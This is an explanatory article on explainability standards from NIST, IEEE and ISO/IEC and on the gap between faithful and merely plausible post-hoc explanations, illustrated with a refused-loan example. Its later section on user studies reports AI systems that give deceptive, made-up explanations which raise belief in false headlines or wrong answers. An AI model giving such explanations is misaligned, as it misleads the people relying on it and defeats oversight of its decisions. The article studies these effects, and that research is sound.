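# Explainability standards and the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations

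## What explainability standards and post-hoc explanations are

Explainability standards, written by standards bodies, set out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system should explain its outputs, such as a refused loan or a flagged medical scan. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on the subject in 2021. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a guide in 2024 and is drafting a separate standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards through a joint committee, published a technical specification in 2025.

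Much of the field these documents cover is post-hoc explanation, in which someone analyses a trained model and produces an account of why it gives its outputs. The account is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about the model. A standards body therefore has to decide whether to require explanations that are true of the model's computation or to accept ones that people find convincing.

### A refused loan

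Suppose that a lender runs an application through a computer model and sends the applicant a refusal that gives one reason, "low income". The model is a mathematical function that turns facts about an applicant into a decision. Its parameters are numbers that an algorithm, not a person, adjusts during training until the model's predictions fit the records of who repaid past loans. In the technical specification TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) define machine learning as optimising a model's parameters so that its behaviour "reflects the data or experience".

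The input features are the facts that go into the model, such as income, existing debt and missed payments. ISO/IEC note that an input feature need not match anything the applicant typed into the form, because software may process the entries first. For example, a declared salary might reach the model only as a ratio of debt to salary. An explanation that cites "low income" would then describe the input only loosely.

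Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in the NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give "approved or denied" as the output for a loan application. ISO/IEC call that part the decision, and use "output" for everything the system returns, including any explanation. The distinction is worth keeping because the decision "refused" and the explanation "low income" may come from different computations, even when they appear in the same letter.

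### Models that a person can read, and models that nobody can

With some models the reason is easy to check. Say the lender uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With income and debt in thousands of dollars, and weights invented for the purpose, the score might be:

score = −1.2 + 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.04 × debt

The model converts the score into a probability of repayment, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The lender approves when the probability is at least one half, which happens when the score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of 20,000 dollars, one missed payment and a debt of 10,000 dollars scores −1.4, which gives a repayment probability of about 20 percent, so the lender refuses. Removing the debt and the missed payment would raise the score only to −0.2, which is still a refusal. Raising the income alone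 to 48,000 dollars would lead to approval. "Low income" is therefore a true reason for the refusal, though not a complete one, and anybody who has the four numbers can confirm it.

Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable, because the model is itself the explanation. They include regression and decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of simple questions. ISO/IEC use the terms intrinsic or inherent interpretability for a model that holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. Access to the model is not enough, because a structure of millions of parameters, they note, is not usually intelligible.

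A large neural network is the standard example of an opaque model. The lender's engineers can print every parameter and still be unable to tell why the network refused this applicant. People often call such a model a black box, but that phrase covers two situations that ISO/IEC distinguish. An outsider can obtain only the outputs of a closed box. The logistic regression above becomes a closed box if the lender puts it behind a web service and keeps the weights secret. An opaque box is not intrinsically interpretable to anyone, whatever their access. Confusingly, Phillips and colleagues use "closed-box" as a general replacement for "black-box". Such mismatches are common. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed European, American and British policy documents in *Explainability in AI Policies* and found no consensus among AI standards writers on what "explainability" or "interpretability"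 means.

Lenders are usually said to choose black-box models for their accuracy, since some researchers hold that interpretable models predict less well. Phillips and colleagues contrast this with the view of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in many cases an interpretable model is just as accurate. She says anyone making a high-stakes decision should avoid a black-box model unless they can prove that no interpretable model matches its accuracy. If she is right about lending, lenders can largely avoid the difficulty with post-hoc explanations. A lender that keeps its neural network anyway needs a separate method to produce its reasons.

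### Explanations made afterwards

The explanation usually comes from a second piece of software. Phillips and colleagues point out that post-hoc tools can often work without any knowledge of a model's internals, as long as they can query it on inputs they choose. Such a tool might submit many altered copies of the loan application, some with a higher income and others with a smaller debt, record which copies the model approves, and summarize the pattern as a reason. A lender can also apply such a tool to a readable model, though the demand is for explaining opaque ones.

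Explanations also differ in how much they cover. "Low income" is a local explanation because it concerns one decision. A global explanation describes how the model makes predictions in general, for instance by listing the rules or features that determine them. Logistic regression provides both, since the weights are a global explanation and putting one applicant's figures into the formula gives a local one. Phillips and colleagues observe that a logistic regression can be either the lender's actual model or an approximation of an opaque one. The arithmetic above explains the refusal if the formula makes the decisions, but if someone fitted the formula to imitate a neural network, the arithmetic explains only what the imitation would have done.

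Low income may sound like the right reason for the refusal without being what caused it. Suppose the network relied mainly on the applicant's postcode. Because postcodes and incomes are correlated in the lender's records, "low income" would convince the applicant and would even fit most of the network's other refusals. She might then spend a year raising her income, apply again from the same address, and be refused again. The letter would be the same whether the network had relied on her income or her postcode. Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what produced the output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing readers find it.

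### Specifications, guides and reports

A standards body's power to oblige the lender to do better depends first on what kind of document it has published. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021), which covers drafting, defines a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. An International Standard is a standard that ISO or IEC has adopted and published.

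TS 6254 is a technical specification, which has a lesser status than an International Standard. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification when an International Standard may follow one day but cannot yet, because support falls short, consensus is in doubt or the subject is still developing. Unsettled technology is the likely reason here, since the introduction to TS 6254 describes methods for explainability as "emerging" and the field's terminology as inconsistent. ISO/IEC (2025) catalogue the document as a Technical Specification, although sales catalogues list its stage as "International Standard published", a generic label for the end of the publishing process. Under the current edition of Part 1 of the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), publication requires approval from two thirds of the committee's participating national members who vote. The same rules allow binding provisions in a technical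 specification but forbid them in a technical report, which is purely informative. The status of TS 6254 therefore does not settle how much it requires.

The IEEE's vocabulary is more ambiguous, because "IEEE standard" has a broad sense and a narrow one. In its *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) uses the phrase broadly for everything it issues, then classifies the documents by how binding they are. Standards in the narrow sense contain mandatory requirements. Recommended practices present the procedures that the IEEE prefers. Guides suggest alternative approaches to good practice without making clear-cut recommendations. IEEE SA (2024) lists IEEE 2894, on explainable AI, as an "Active Standard", but the abstract on the same page describes it as a guide. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its product follows "an IEEE standard on explainable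 AI" without having met any mandatory requirement. The IEEE's other project on the subject, P2976 (the P marks a project), is a standard in the narrow sense but is unfinished.

NIST issues standards for the US government in a series called the Federal Information Processing Standards, but it published *Four Principles* as an interagency or internal report. NIST describes its interagency and internal reports as covering work done for outside sponsors and results "of transitory or limited interest". The report's influence comes from its arguments and the agency's name. Phillips and colleagues present their principles as a proposal and as a guide for future research and measurement.

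### Shall, should and can

In a standards document, the verb in a sentence shows how binding the sentence is. ISO and IEC define what each verb means in their Directives. The IEEE SA style manual gives "should", "may" and "can" much the same meanings in its chapter *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*. The examples in this table are invented.

| Verb | Kind of provision | Example | Consequence for a lender that does otherwise |
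|---|---|---|---|
| shall | requirement | "The explanation shall name the feature that changed the decision." | It cannot claim conformity. |
| should | recommendation | "The explanation should name the feature that changed the decision." | It can still claim conformity. |
| may | permission | "The explanation may leave out features with little effect." | None; it has passed up an option. |
| can | possibility or capability | "An explanation can help an applicant to contest a refusal." | None; the sentence only states a fact. |

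A claim of conformity states that a product, service or organisation meets the requirements of a given document. It covers only the "shall" sentences. *Body of an IEEE draft standard*, a chapter of the IEEE SA manual, distinguishes normative text, which determines conformance, from informative text, which does not. If a document does not require explanations to be true, a lender can conform to it fully and still send out false ones.

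ISO and IEC state that their documents are not binding by themselves. They become binding through a law that refers to them or through a contract. For example, a bank buying a credit-scoring system could write a standard into the purchase agreement, and the supplier would then have to meet the requirements that the standard marks with "shall".

Two drafting rules in the Directives bear on faithfulness. The first is that requirements must be objectively verifiable, which rules out subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". An ISO committee therefore could not require an explanation to be "sufficiently faithful"; it would have to specify a test and a passing result. The second rule is to specify performance rather than design wherever possible. The Directives give the example of a table, for which drafters should specify the required stability and strength rather than four wooden legs.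 For explanations, this favours stating what any tool's explanations have to achieve over making one tool compulsory. Both rules depend on a way to measure faithfulness. If nobody can measure it reliably, a committee cannot properly make it a requirement.

### The sequence of publication

NIST moved first, releasing a draft of *Four Principles* in August 2020. It asked for responses in its *Call for Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), held a workshop in January 2021 and published the final report that September. By then the IEEE had started work on P2976, which IEEE SA's *Standard for XAI* (2021) records as authorised on 10 February 2021, with an expiry date at the end of 2025. The IEEE's guide, IEEE 2894, came out first. The IEEE SA board approved it on 15 February 2024, and IEEE (2024) published it on 30 August. ISO and IEC followed with TS 6254 in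 September 2025.

P2976 was by then close to its deadline. On 4 November 2025 the IEEE SA board re-authorised the project in modified form, under the new title *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (IEEE SA, 2025). The IEEE SA committee that reviews such requests had also recommended extending the working group's deadline to 31 December 2027 (IEEE SA, 2025).

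## How a faithful explanation differs from a plausible one

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a short opinion piece about language-processing systems, is the usual reference for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process", and plausibility as how convincing people find it. They complain that researchers often conflate the two or never state which one they are testing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the matter has legal consequences.

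Output fidelity is a third property, and people often mistake it for faithfulness. It applies to surrogate models, the simple models that analysts fit to imitate complex ones. A surrogate's output fidelity is the share of inputs in some test set for which it gives the same output as the original. For a model f, a surrogate g and a set D of n inputs:

output fidelity = (number of inputs x in D with g(x) = f(x)) / n

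When the explanation is not a program, researchers can ask people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, a procedure called forward simulation. TS 6254 uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for a concept closely related to output fidelity.

An explanation can be plausible, faithful or useful for prediction without being the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate component, trained on justifications written by people, writes a justification for the model's decision. These justifications tend to be plausible, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model reached its decision. Suppose instead that a lender's network refuses an applicant because she typed her name in lower case. An explanation giving that reason would be faithful, but hardly anyone would believe it. The statement "the model gave some weight to your postcode" may also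 be faithful, but nobody could predict a decision from it. A rule based on the last digit of each applicant's file number might, by luck, match every decision in a small set of records while being neither faithful nor plausible.

Definitions of "explanation" often do not explicitly require explanations to be true. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare four definitions from research on software requirements, all of which depend on whether the information helps its audience understand something. Even if understanding a model requires true beliefs about it, a developer applying such a definition will probably just ask users whether they understood, and a false explanation can pass that test. Leue and colleagues propose adding correctness to the definition.

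### A surrogate that matches every decision

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 applicants. The 600 with high incomes all have postcodes in the north of the city, and the 400 with low incomes all have postcodes in the south. The lender's model uses only the postcode. An analyst who cannot see inside the model fits a surrogate that uses only income.

| Income band | Postcode group | Applicants in the records | Model's decision | Surrogate's prediction |
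|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | north | 600 | approve | approve |
| low | south | 400 | refuse | refuse |
| high | south | 0 | refuse | approve |
| low | north | 0 | approve | refuse |

The surrogate matches the model on all 1,000 records, so its output fidelity is 100 percent. It is also plausible, because it relies on income, which people expect lenders to consider. But the model never uses income, so all 400 refusal letters based on the surrogate give a false reason.

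Then a well-paid nurse who lives in the south applies. The model refuses her but the surrogate predicts approval, so the lender's software has no reason to give in her refusal letter. If the analyst adds her to the records and recalculates, output fidelity falls only to 1,000 out of 1,001, or 99.9 percent, even though the surrogate is wrong about the deciding feature in all 1,001 cases. If the analyst instead tested each of the table's four rows once, the score would be 50 percent. Output fidelity depends on the test inputs, so a score tells readers little unless they know which inputs were used.

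An analyst who can query the model can test it on an invented applicant with a high income and a southern postcode instead of waiting for one like the nurse to apply, but an auditor who has only the lender's records can't run that test. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that much of the research on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state this assumption without defending it. It fails here if "the same predictions" means the same predictions on the available data.

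Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) defend surrogates of roughly this kind in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*. They borrow from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must agree with everything observed but need not be true of what lies behind the observations. Their surrogate must reproduce the model's output on every recorded case, which is stricter than usual practice, and whoever maintains it must revise it when a new case disagrees. They don't claim to have found the model's "true reasoning". The income surrogate would meet their standard until the nurse applied, and then the lender would have to revise it.

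This seems a reasonable way to keep a record of what a model has done, but it does not justify the letters. "We refused you because of your low income" is a statement about what caused the refusal, and Müller and colleagues decline to make statements of that kind.

### Two programs that compute the same function

Invented applicants would have exposed the income surrogate. But even a tester who could try every possible input would not learn how a program reaches its answers. Take a lender that looks at three warning flags: missed payments, high debt and a short job history. One program, the counter, adds up the flags and refuses if there are two or more. Another, the tie-breaker, first compares the flags for missed payments and debt. It refuses if both are raised and approves if neither is. If only one is raised, it refuses when the job history flag is raised and approves when it isn't. The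 two programs give the same answer for all eight possible combinations of flags.

Both programs refuse an applicant with missed payments and high debt but a long job history. "The program found two warning flags out of three" accurately describes what the counter did, but the tie-breaker never checked her job history or counted anything. Since no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish the programs, an explanation can be faithful to the function (which output goes with which input) without being faithful to the computation (the steps from input to output). The phrase "true reasoning process" in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition suggests the computation, though many of the tests they survey examine only the function.

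For many purposes, an explanation only needs to be right about the function, meaning how the output varies with the input. That is enough for an applicant who wants to know what change would get her a loan, or for a bank that wants to forecast approvals. Other people need to know about the computation, meaning the steps that produce the output. An auditor may ask whether a network works out applicants' ethnic origin on the way to its decision. A regulator who has forbidden the lender to consult job histories also needs to know the steps, since for this applicant the tie-breaker complied and the counter did not. So do engineers who want to repair a model by editing its parts. Knowing the mechanism also makes claims about untested inputs safer, because nobody can try every input to a real neural network.

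### Causal abstraction

Checking the computation means intervening inside the program. The most developed theory of how to do this is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) offer in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover intelligible algorithms from neural networks. They observe that engineers in one sense already know everything about how a network causes its outputs, because they have all the weights and can redo the arithmetic, but they lack a version that a person can follow. Under the theory, a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of that arithmetic when each of its variables corresponds to some group of the network's parts and changing those parts has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

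The loan programs show how the test works. Suppose someone explains an opaque program by saying that it counts flags. This explanation is a small causal model in which the flags determine a total and the total determines the answer. The tester picks the part of the program that supposedly holds the total, runs the program on an applicant with three flags, and records the value in that part. Then she runs the program on an applicant with no flags and, partway through, replaces the value in that part with the recorded one. If the part holds the total, the program should refuse the second applicant, because a total of three means refusal.

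The counter does refuse, but the tie-breaker approves. Its only intermediate value is whether the flags for missed payments and debt agree. The flags agree for both applicants, so overwriting the value changes nothing. The explanation is therefore false of the tie-breaker, even though it correctly predicts every one of the program's ordinary outputs.

Geiger and colleagues call this operation an interchange intervention. They score an explanation by the proportion of swaps for which it correctly predicts the program's output. If the tester only swaps in values from the same applicant, nothing inside the program changes, and the score measures only whether the explanation's outputs match the program's. LIME, a popular tool, fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour around a single input. Geiger and colleagues point out that it gives the same explanation for any two models that behave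 identically, so it reveals nothing about their internal structure.

The test's weakness is that the tester chooses which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the explanation. A total, for example, may be stored as a pattern spread over many neurons, so the tester needs a mathematical map to translate the pattern into a number. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm, so every explanation would pass. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, a restriction that rests on a hypothesis about how networks encode information. A standards committee that wanted to require faithfulness to the computation would have to restrict the maps its test allows and justify that restriction.

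### Matters of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against demanding perfect faithfulness. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will depart from what the model did. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to any method. By 2020 researchers had published a string of such refutations, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider unproductive. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for graded measures that would help researchers decide when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough to explain models that judge the sentiment of film reviews but not models that answer questions, or faithful enough in some regions of the input space but not others. They leave it to others to devise these measures.

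They are also suspicious of models that are supposed to need no separate explanation. Researchers had treated attention mechanisms, which assign weights to the words of an input, as inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on whether the weights showed what drove the output. They therefore hold that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same testing as a post-hoc explanation. This requirement qualifies the case for interpretable models but does not defeat it, because a formula with four visible numbers passes the test easily.

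Geiger and colleagues give a general method for measuring the degree to which an explanation is faithful. The tester chooses how to score a mismatch, which interventions to try and how to combine the results. In one example, a program adds two whole numbers, and a simplified account rounds both down to a multiple of ten before adding. The account is off by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. That happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. Different choices would give a different score, and Geiger and colleagues think the right choice depends on the use.

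A faithfulness score is informative only if readers know what it measures. The income surrogate scored 99.9 percent for matching the model's outputs, but it should score zero for identifying the feature behind them. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) trace much of the disagreement among published faithfulness metrics to uncertainty about what is being scored. They argue that a reason such as "low income" could mean that the decision depended on low income or that low income was sufficient for the decision.

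Faithful and plausible explanations differ when an output is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. For example, the logistic regression in the refused-loan case approves applicants who score zero or more. Suppose an applicant has an income of $20,000, a debt of $10,000 and four missed payments.

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | −3.8 | refuse |
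| income rises to 48,000 | −2.4 | refuse |
| no missed payments | −0.6 | refuse |
| both | 0.8 | approve |

An applicant with a low income and missed payments was refused, and either problem alone would have been enough. Correcting only one would not have changed the decision, so a tester who checked one feature at a time would conclude that the refusal depended on neither and had no cause. Shanklin and colleagues hold that whether a reason is a feature the decision depended on, or one that was enough for a refusal, must be settled by the purpose of the explanation. An applicant who hopes to do better next year needs to hear both reasons.

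Knowing how the decision was computed can sometimes settle the question. A lender's program might check missed payments first and stop as soon as it finds three or more. For this applicant, it would never reach the rule about income, so her low income would be enough to justify refusal but would play no part in the decision. Logistic regression, by contrast, adds up every term for every applicant, so both factors did lower her score.

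A simplified explanation can still be faithful. Under the theory of causal abstraction, it can ignore some variables, merge several into one, and merge different values of the same variable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this last kind of merging with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is more detailed than "because the target was red", but it is a worse explanation because it implies that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. Similarly, if a model treats all incomes below 25,000 dollars alike, "your income is below 25,000" describes it better than "your income is 19,640".

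A simplified explanation becomes unfaithful when it leads readers to believe something false about the model. Low income was one of several reasons for the decision on the applicant with four missed payments, but a one-line letter citing "low income" will probably lead readers to think it was the only one. NIST's defence of simpler explanations for some audiences can justify leaving reasons out, but it hardly justifies citing income when the model relied on postcode.

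### What explanations do to the people who read them

Experiments suggest that readers notice when an explanation is nonsense but can rarely tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. This is a reason for a standards body not to leave that judgment to them.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, recruited 327 people, 286 of whom gave valid responses. Each participant judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then saw the same tweets again with a classifier's verdicts. Depending on the group, the classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time, and its verdicts came with no explanation, with highlights on the four words that mattered most to the verdict, or with highlights on four random words. To check how faithful the highlights were, the researchers gave the classifiers only the highlighted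 words. The most accurate classifier repeated its original verdict for 98 percent of tweets when given the chosen words and 74 percent when given the random ones.

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. With the middling classifier, the average trust score was 2.6 both without an explanation and with faithful highlights, but 2.2 with random highlights. With the best classifier, either kind of highlight lowered reported trust from 3.0 to 2.7. Yet when that classifier made a mistake, people who saw faithful highlights gave up their own correct answer in 36 percent of the possible cases, against 17 percent with random highlights and 6 percent with none. Those percentages are rough, since each participant met only about one such mistake, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous. The results do suggest that a faithful explanation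 can make a wrong output more persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment did not test plausible but unfaithful explanations, the most worrying case, because the random highlights were neither plausible nor faithful.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A heat map on each chart marked the stretch of the line that had supposedly decided its class. The researchers had built the AI's rule, so they could set the heat map's overlap with the true stretch at 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 new charts. Their predictions were less accurate at 70 percent overlap than at 100, but no less accurate at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive.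 Even with perfect heat maps, only some participants did much better than chance.

Their exploratory analyses found that some participants predicted the AI's decisions well but, like the income surrogate, described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. The same analyses found that participants' ratings matched their actual accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If that holds up, asking users whether an explanation helped will be least informative when the explanation is wrong.

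Other recent studies test whether explanations help people catch wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answers, and another also saw explanations written by a different language model to justify the answers. Such explanations cannot be reports of how the first model reached its answers, however well they read.

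Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61 percent of the correct ones, while those who also saw supporting explanations accepted 75 percent. For wrong answers, the published accuracy figures imply a rise from about 53 to about 58 percent. Because acceptance rose more for correct answers than for wrong ones, these results are more favorable to the explanations than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that they are persuasive but not informative. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47 percent, for people who saw no explanation, although the paper says explanations increased this "false trust". With 25 people in a group, none of these differences is reliable. The most promising result came from a group that saw arguments both for and against each answer and accepted 68 percent of the correct answers but only about 47 percent of the wrong ones.

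*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations. The added detail raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 67.8 to 77.4 percent. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice went from 43.8 to 35.4 percent, which the study treats as no detectable shift. The share of good decisions rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, but much of that gain came from the AI being right so often. If the same rates held for an AI that was right half the time, the added detail would raise the share by less than one percentage point.

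Some of an explanation's persuasive effect seems to come from people agreeing with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that when people read flawed chains of reasoning from a model, whether they agreed with the conclusion influenced their trust more than anything else. Those who missed the flaw trusted the model almost as much as people who had read a sound version. Prior experience of AI may help. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations were most convincing to participants who had none, whether or not the AI was right. Checking the evidence may also help, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found only a correlation. People tended to report relying on the AI more if they used its explanations and less if they used the underlying evidence.

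An explanation can also strengthen belief in a falsehood. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate the truth of statements on a five-point scale before and after feedback from an AI. When the AI labelled a false news headline as true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and adding a made-up explanation raised it by a further 0.32. The explanations were about the headlines, not the AI's workings, so the experiment measured only the effect of plausibility.

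Feedback offers some protection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models could persuade people of false answers to scientific reasoning questions. The models were less persuasive once people had learned from outside feedback that they were often wrong, but the correction was far from complete. Nobody tells a refused borrower whether the reason in the letter was the real one, so she lacks even this protection.

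Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model they do not understand. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the answers with the more sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the system reached its answers.

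## NIST's principle of explanation accuracy

Readers can rarely tell whether a convincing explanation is true, so someone else has to require that it is. *Four Principles*, by Phillips and colleagues, includes this requirement, but the report is not binding. How much it requires depends on a few words, some of which changed between the draft and the final text. The table paraphrases both versions, using the extract in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020) for the draft.

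| Principle | Draft, 2020 | Final text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives evidence or reasons for all outputs. | The system gives or contains evidence or reasons for outputs and/or processes. |
| Meaningful | Individual users can understand the explanation. | The intended consumers can understand the explanation. |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the process that generated the output. | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output and/or accurately reflects the system's process. |
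| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it is confident enough. | The system operates only under those conditions, and when it is confident enough. |

A system must offer some explanation to count as explainable. Phillips and colleagues treat the other three principles as properties of that explanation, and the explanation principle by itself sets no standard of quality. Phillips and Przybocki, two of the NIST authors, had put this more bluntly in an earlier paper on face recognition, *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (2020). They wrote that the evidence need not "even make sense" and suggested that a voice-recognition system could meet the principle with a confidence score alone.

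The meaningful principle adds that the intended reader must understand the explanation. If a letter gives an applicant's income as the reason for her rejection, when the network used her postcode, it still meets both the explanation and meaningful principles because it gives a reason and she understands it. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that neither principle requires an explanation to reflect correctly how the system generated its output, whereas the accuracy principle "imposes veracity on a system's explanations".

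Phillips and Przybocki illustrate the gap with a system that correctly recognises a car. An explanation that the object has two legs and three wings would be obviously wrong, but one that cites its size and four wheels would seem plausible even if the system had actually matched the object to a car in its training data. The summary list in their paper defines explanation accuracy as giving explanations that are "understandable, meaningful, and acceptable to individual users". That definition would make the principle a demand for plausibility, but the discussion after the list contradicts it, so it was presumably a copying error.

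The knowledge limits principle fits less well with the others because it concerns when a system should answer at all. Phillips and colleagues imagine a bird species classifier that is given a photograph of an apple. They say its reply that it found no bird is both an answer and an explanation. But a lender's network could withhold a decision on every application outside its competence and still give inaccurate explanations of its decisions on the rest.

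### The wording of the principle

Phillips and colleagues define "explanation", "output" and "process" but not "reason". In ordinary English, the reason for a decision could be what caused it or what would justify it. The best evidence that they mean the cause is in a later chapter, where they apply the principle to people. They call a person's explanation accurate if it truly reflects the mental processes behind the decision. By that standard, a good justification would fail if it played no part in the decision.

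In their comments on the draft, Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), of the company Truera, asked NIST to be explicit on this point. They argued that an explanation of a single decision should ideally capture causal influence by separating the features that drive the prediction from those that merely accompany them, as with postcode and income. The final principle does not mention causes.

NIST defines "process" broadly to include the procedures, design and workflow underlying a system, its documentation, and information about the data that went into it. The statement "we trained our model on ten years of repayment records" could therefore accurately describe a lender's process without explaining why the model refused a particular applicant.

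Taken literally, the "and/or" in the final text therefore lets a lender meet the principle with a true description of its process and a false reason for the decision, since only one half has to hold. NIST can hardly have intended that. The report elsewhere recognises both outcome-based and process-based explanations, so the principle more likely means that an explanation must be true of whichever it sets out to explain. On that reading, the lender may choose to describe its process, but any reason it gives for the refusal must be right. The report's abstract and its section on explanation accuracy still use the draft's narrower wording, in which the explanation must reflect the process for generating the output. A reader who wanted the stricter requirement could quote those passages.

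The change affects counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to differ for the decision to change. The report's example is a traveller who would have caught the train by arriving 15 minutes earlier. Such a statement can be true and reveal nothing about how the railway runs. Likewise, the lender with the four-number formula can truthfully tell its applicant that an income of 48,000 dollars would have led to approval, without disclosing any of the weights. It was doubtful whether this counted as accurate under the draft, which referred to the process, but under the final text it arguably reflects the reason for the decision.

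An apparent misprint confuses the report's discussion of this point. Phillips and colleagues write that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her co-authors argue that explanations "do need to meet the explanation accuracy property". But they then say that Wachter considers counterfactuals sufficient, and that counterfactuals need not reveal a system's inner workings. The passage makes better sense if "do need" should read "do not need".

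Phillips and colleagues conclude that mimicking an opaque model's predictions is not enough for explanation accuracy, citing research showing that an explanation that does so can still mislead its users. This conclusion applies to both halves of the principle and rules out the income surrogate. However, they do not require an explanation to be faithful to the computation. The principle therefore leaves open whether a lender can give "two warning flags out of three" as an acceptable reason when the program reached the same answer without counting flags.

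### Which systems, and how accurate

The principles apply only to systems that are "intended or required to be explainable", which the draft had left unclear. Google (2020) objected that the draft seemed to assume that every AI system needed explaining and that every explanation should meet all four principles, even though someone scrolling past a film recommendation may not care why it appeared. The accounting firm PwC (2020) made a similar complaint and wanted the need for an explanation to depend on the risk of harm. The final executive summary states that some systems may not require explanations, but it doesn't identify which ones do, so legislators, regulators, customers or developers have to decide.

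The report sets no minimum level of accuracy for systems within its scope. Phillips and colleagues say that the principle "allows for flexibility in explanation accuracy metrics" and that such metrics may not be "universal or absolute". They warn that adversaries can exploit an explanation that lacks "100 percent explanation accuracy", but they never define a scale for that percentage. In the conclusion, they write that a system's practical needs will influence how the principles are addressed "(or dismissed)", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the principle imposes anything.

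Phillips and colleagues are firmer in a chapter on risk, where they say that a useful explanation must be accurate as well as meaningful. They describe an examiner who compares photographs of faces using an algorithm that indicates which parts of the face to consult. If it indicates the wrong parts, the examiner could misidentify someone. They add that in criminal justice, an inaccurate account of how an algorithm reached its prediction could cause a miscarriage of justice. These risks are strong grounds for an accuracy threshold, at least in such cases, but the report does not set one.

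### What the commenters wanted

NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than 50 submissions on the draft, from technology companies, banks, insurers, researchers and individuals. Few of those who discussed explanation accuracy opposed the principle outright, but they disagreed about what "accuracy" meant and whether anyone could measure it.

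The draft stated that the principle "imposes accuracy" on explanations. Alt (2020), of the Ethical AI Consortium, pointed out that this was circular, and the final text replaced "accuracy" with "veracity". The change makes the aim clearer, but veracity is no easier to test. IEEE (2020) asked NIST to define "accuracy" fully and to say what an accurate explanation must include. Engineers at the French research institute IRT Saint-Exupery (2020) thought the term was too broad and noted that researchers usually call the property fidelity. They said that measuring it was probably the biggest challenge in the field.

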